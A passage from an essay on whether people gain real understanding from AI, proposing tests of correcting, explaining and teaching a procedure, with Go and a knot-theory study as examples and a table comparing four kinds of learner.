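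One test of knowledge is whether the learner can correct a procedure when it fails. Lackenby and Juhász did this when they replaced their false conjecture. In Go, an assessor could give the learner a position where the engine wrongly evaluates a ring of stones, and see whether the learner notices. Ryu Dong-wan, who runs a Go school in Seoul, warns in 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that children who depend on AI too early may end up able to solve only the problems they already know.

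The learner should be able to teach the procedure to students, who should then pass the same tests without the machine. In the network game, people passed on a machine's strategy by demonstration alone, so a teacher doesn't always need to describe the method.

These are the results one would expect for four kinds of learner:

| Learner | New cases | Explain | Correct | Teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
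| Player who memorised one sequence | No | No | No | Only the moves |
| Player with a reliable feeling for good moves | Yes | Poorly | Sometimes | By example |
| Mathematician who only checked each line | Not necessarily | Each step, but not the plan | An invalid step | The proof, but not the idea |
| Mathematicians in the knot study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By Ryle's argument, the player in the second row knows how to play. Showing that people now know why the moves work also requires the middle two tests, which Nam's remark suggests even the best players would often fail. The mathematician in the third row has the strongest grounds of anyone for believing her result, but she may still be unable to solve the next problem.
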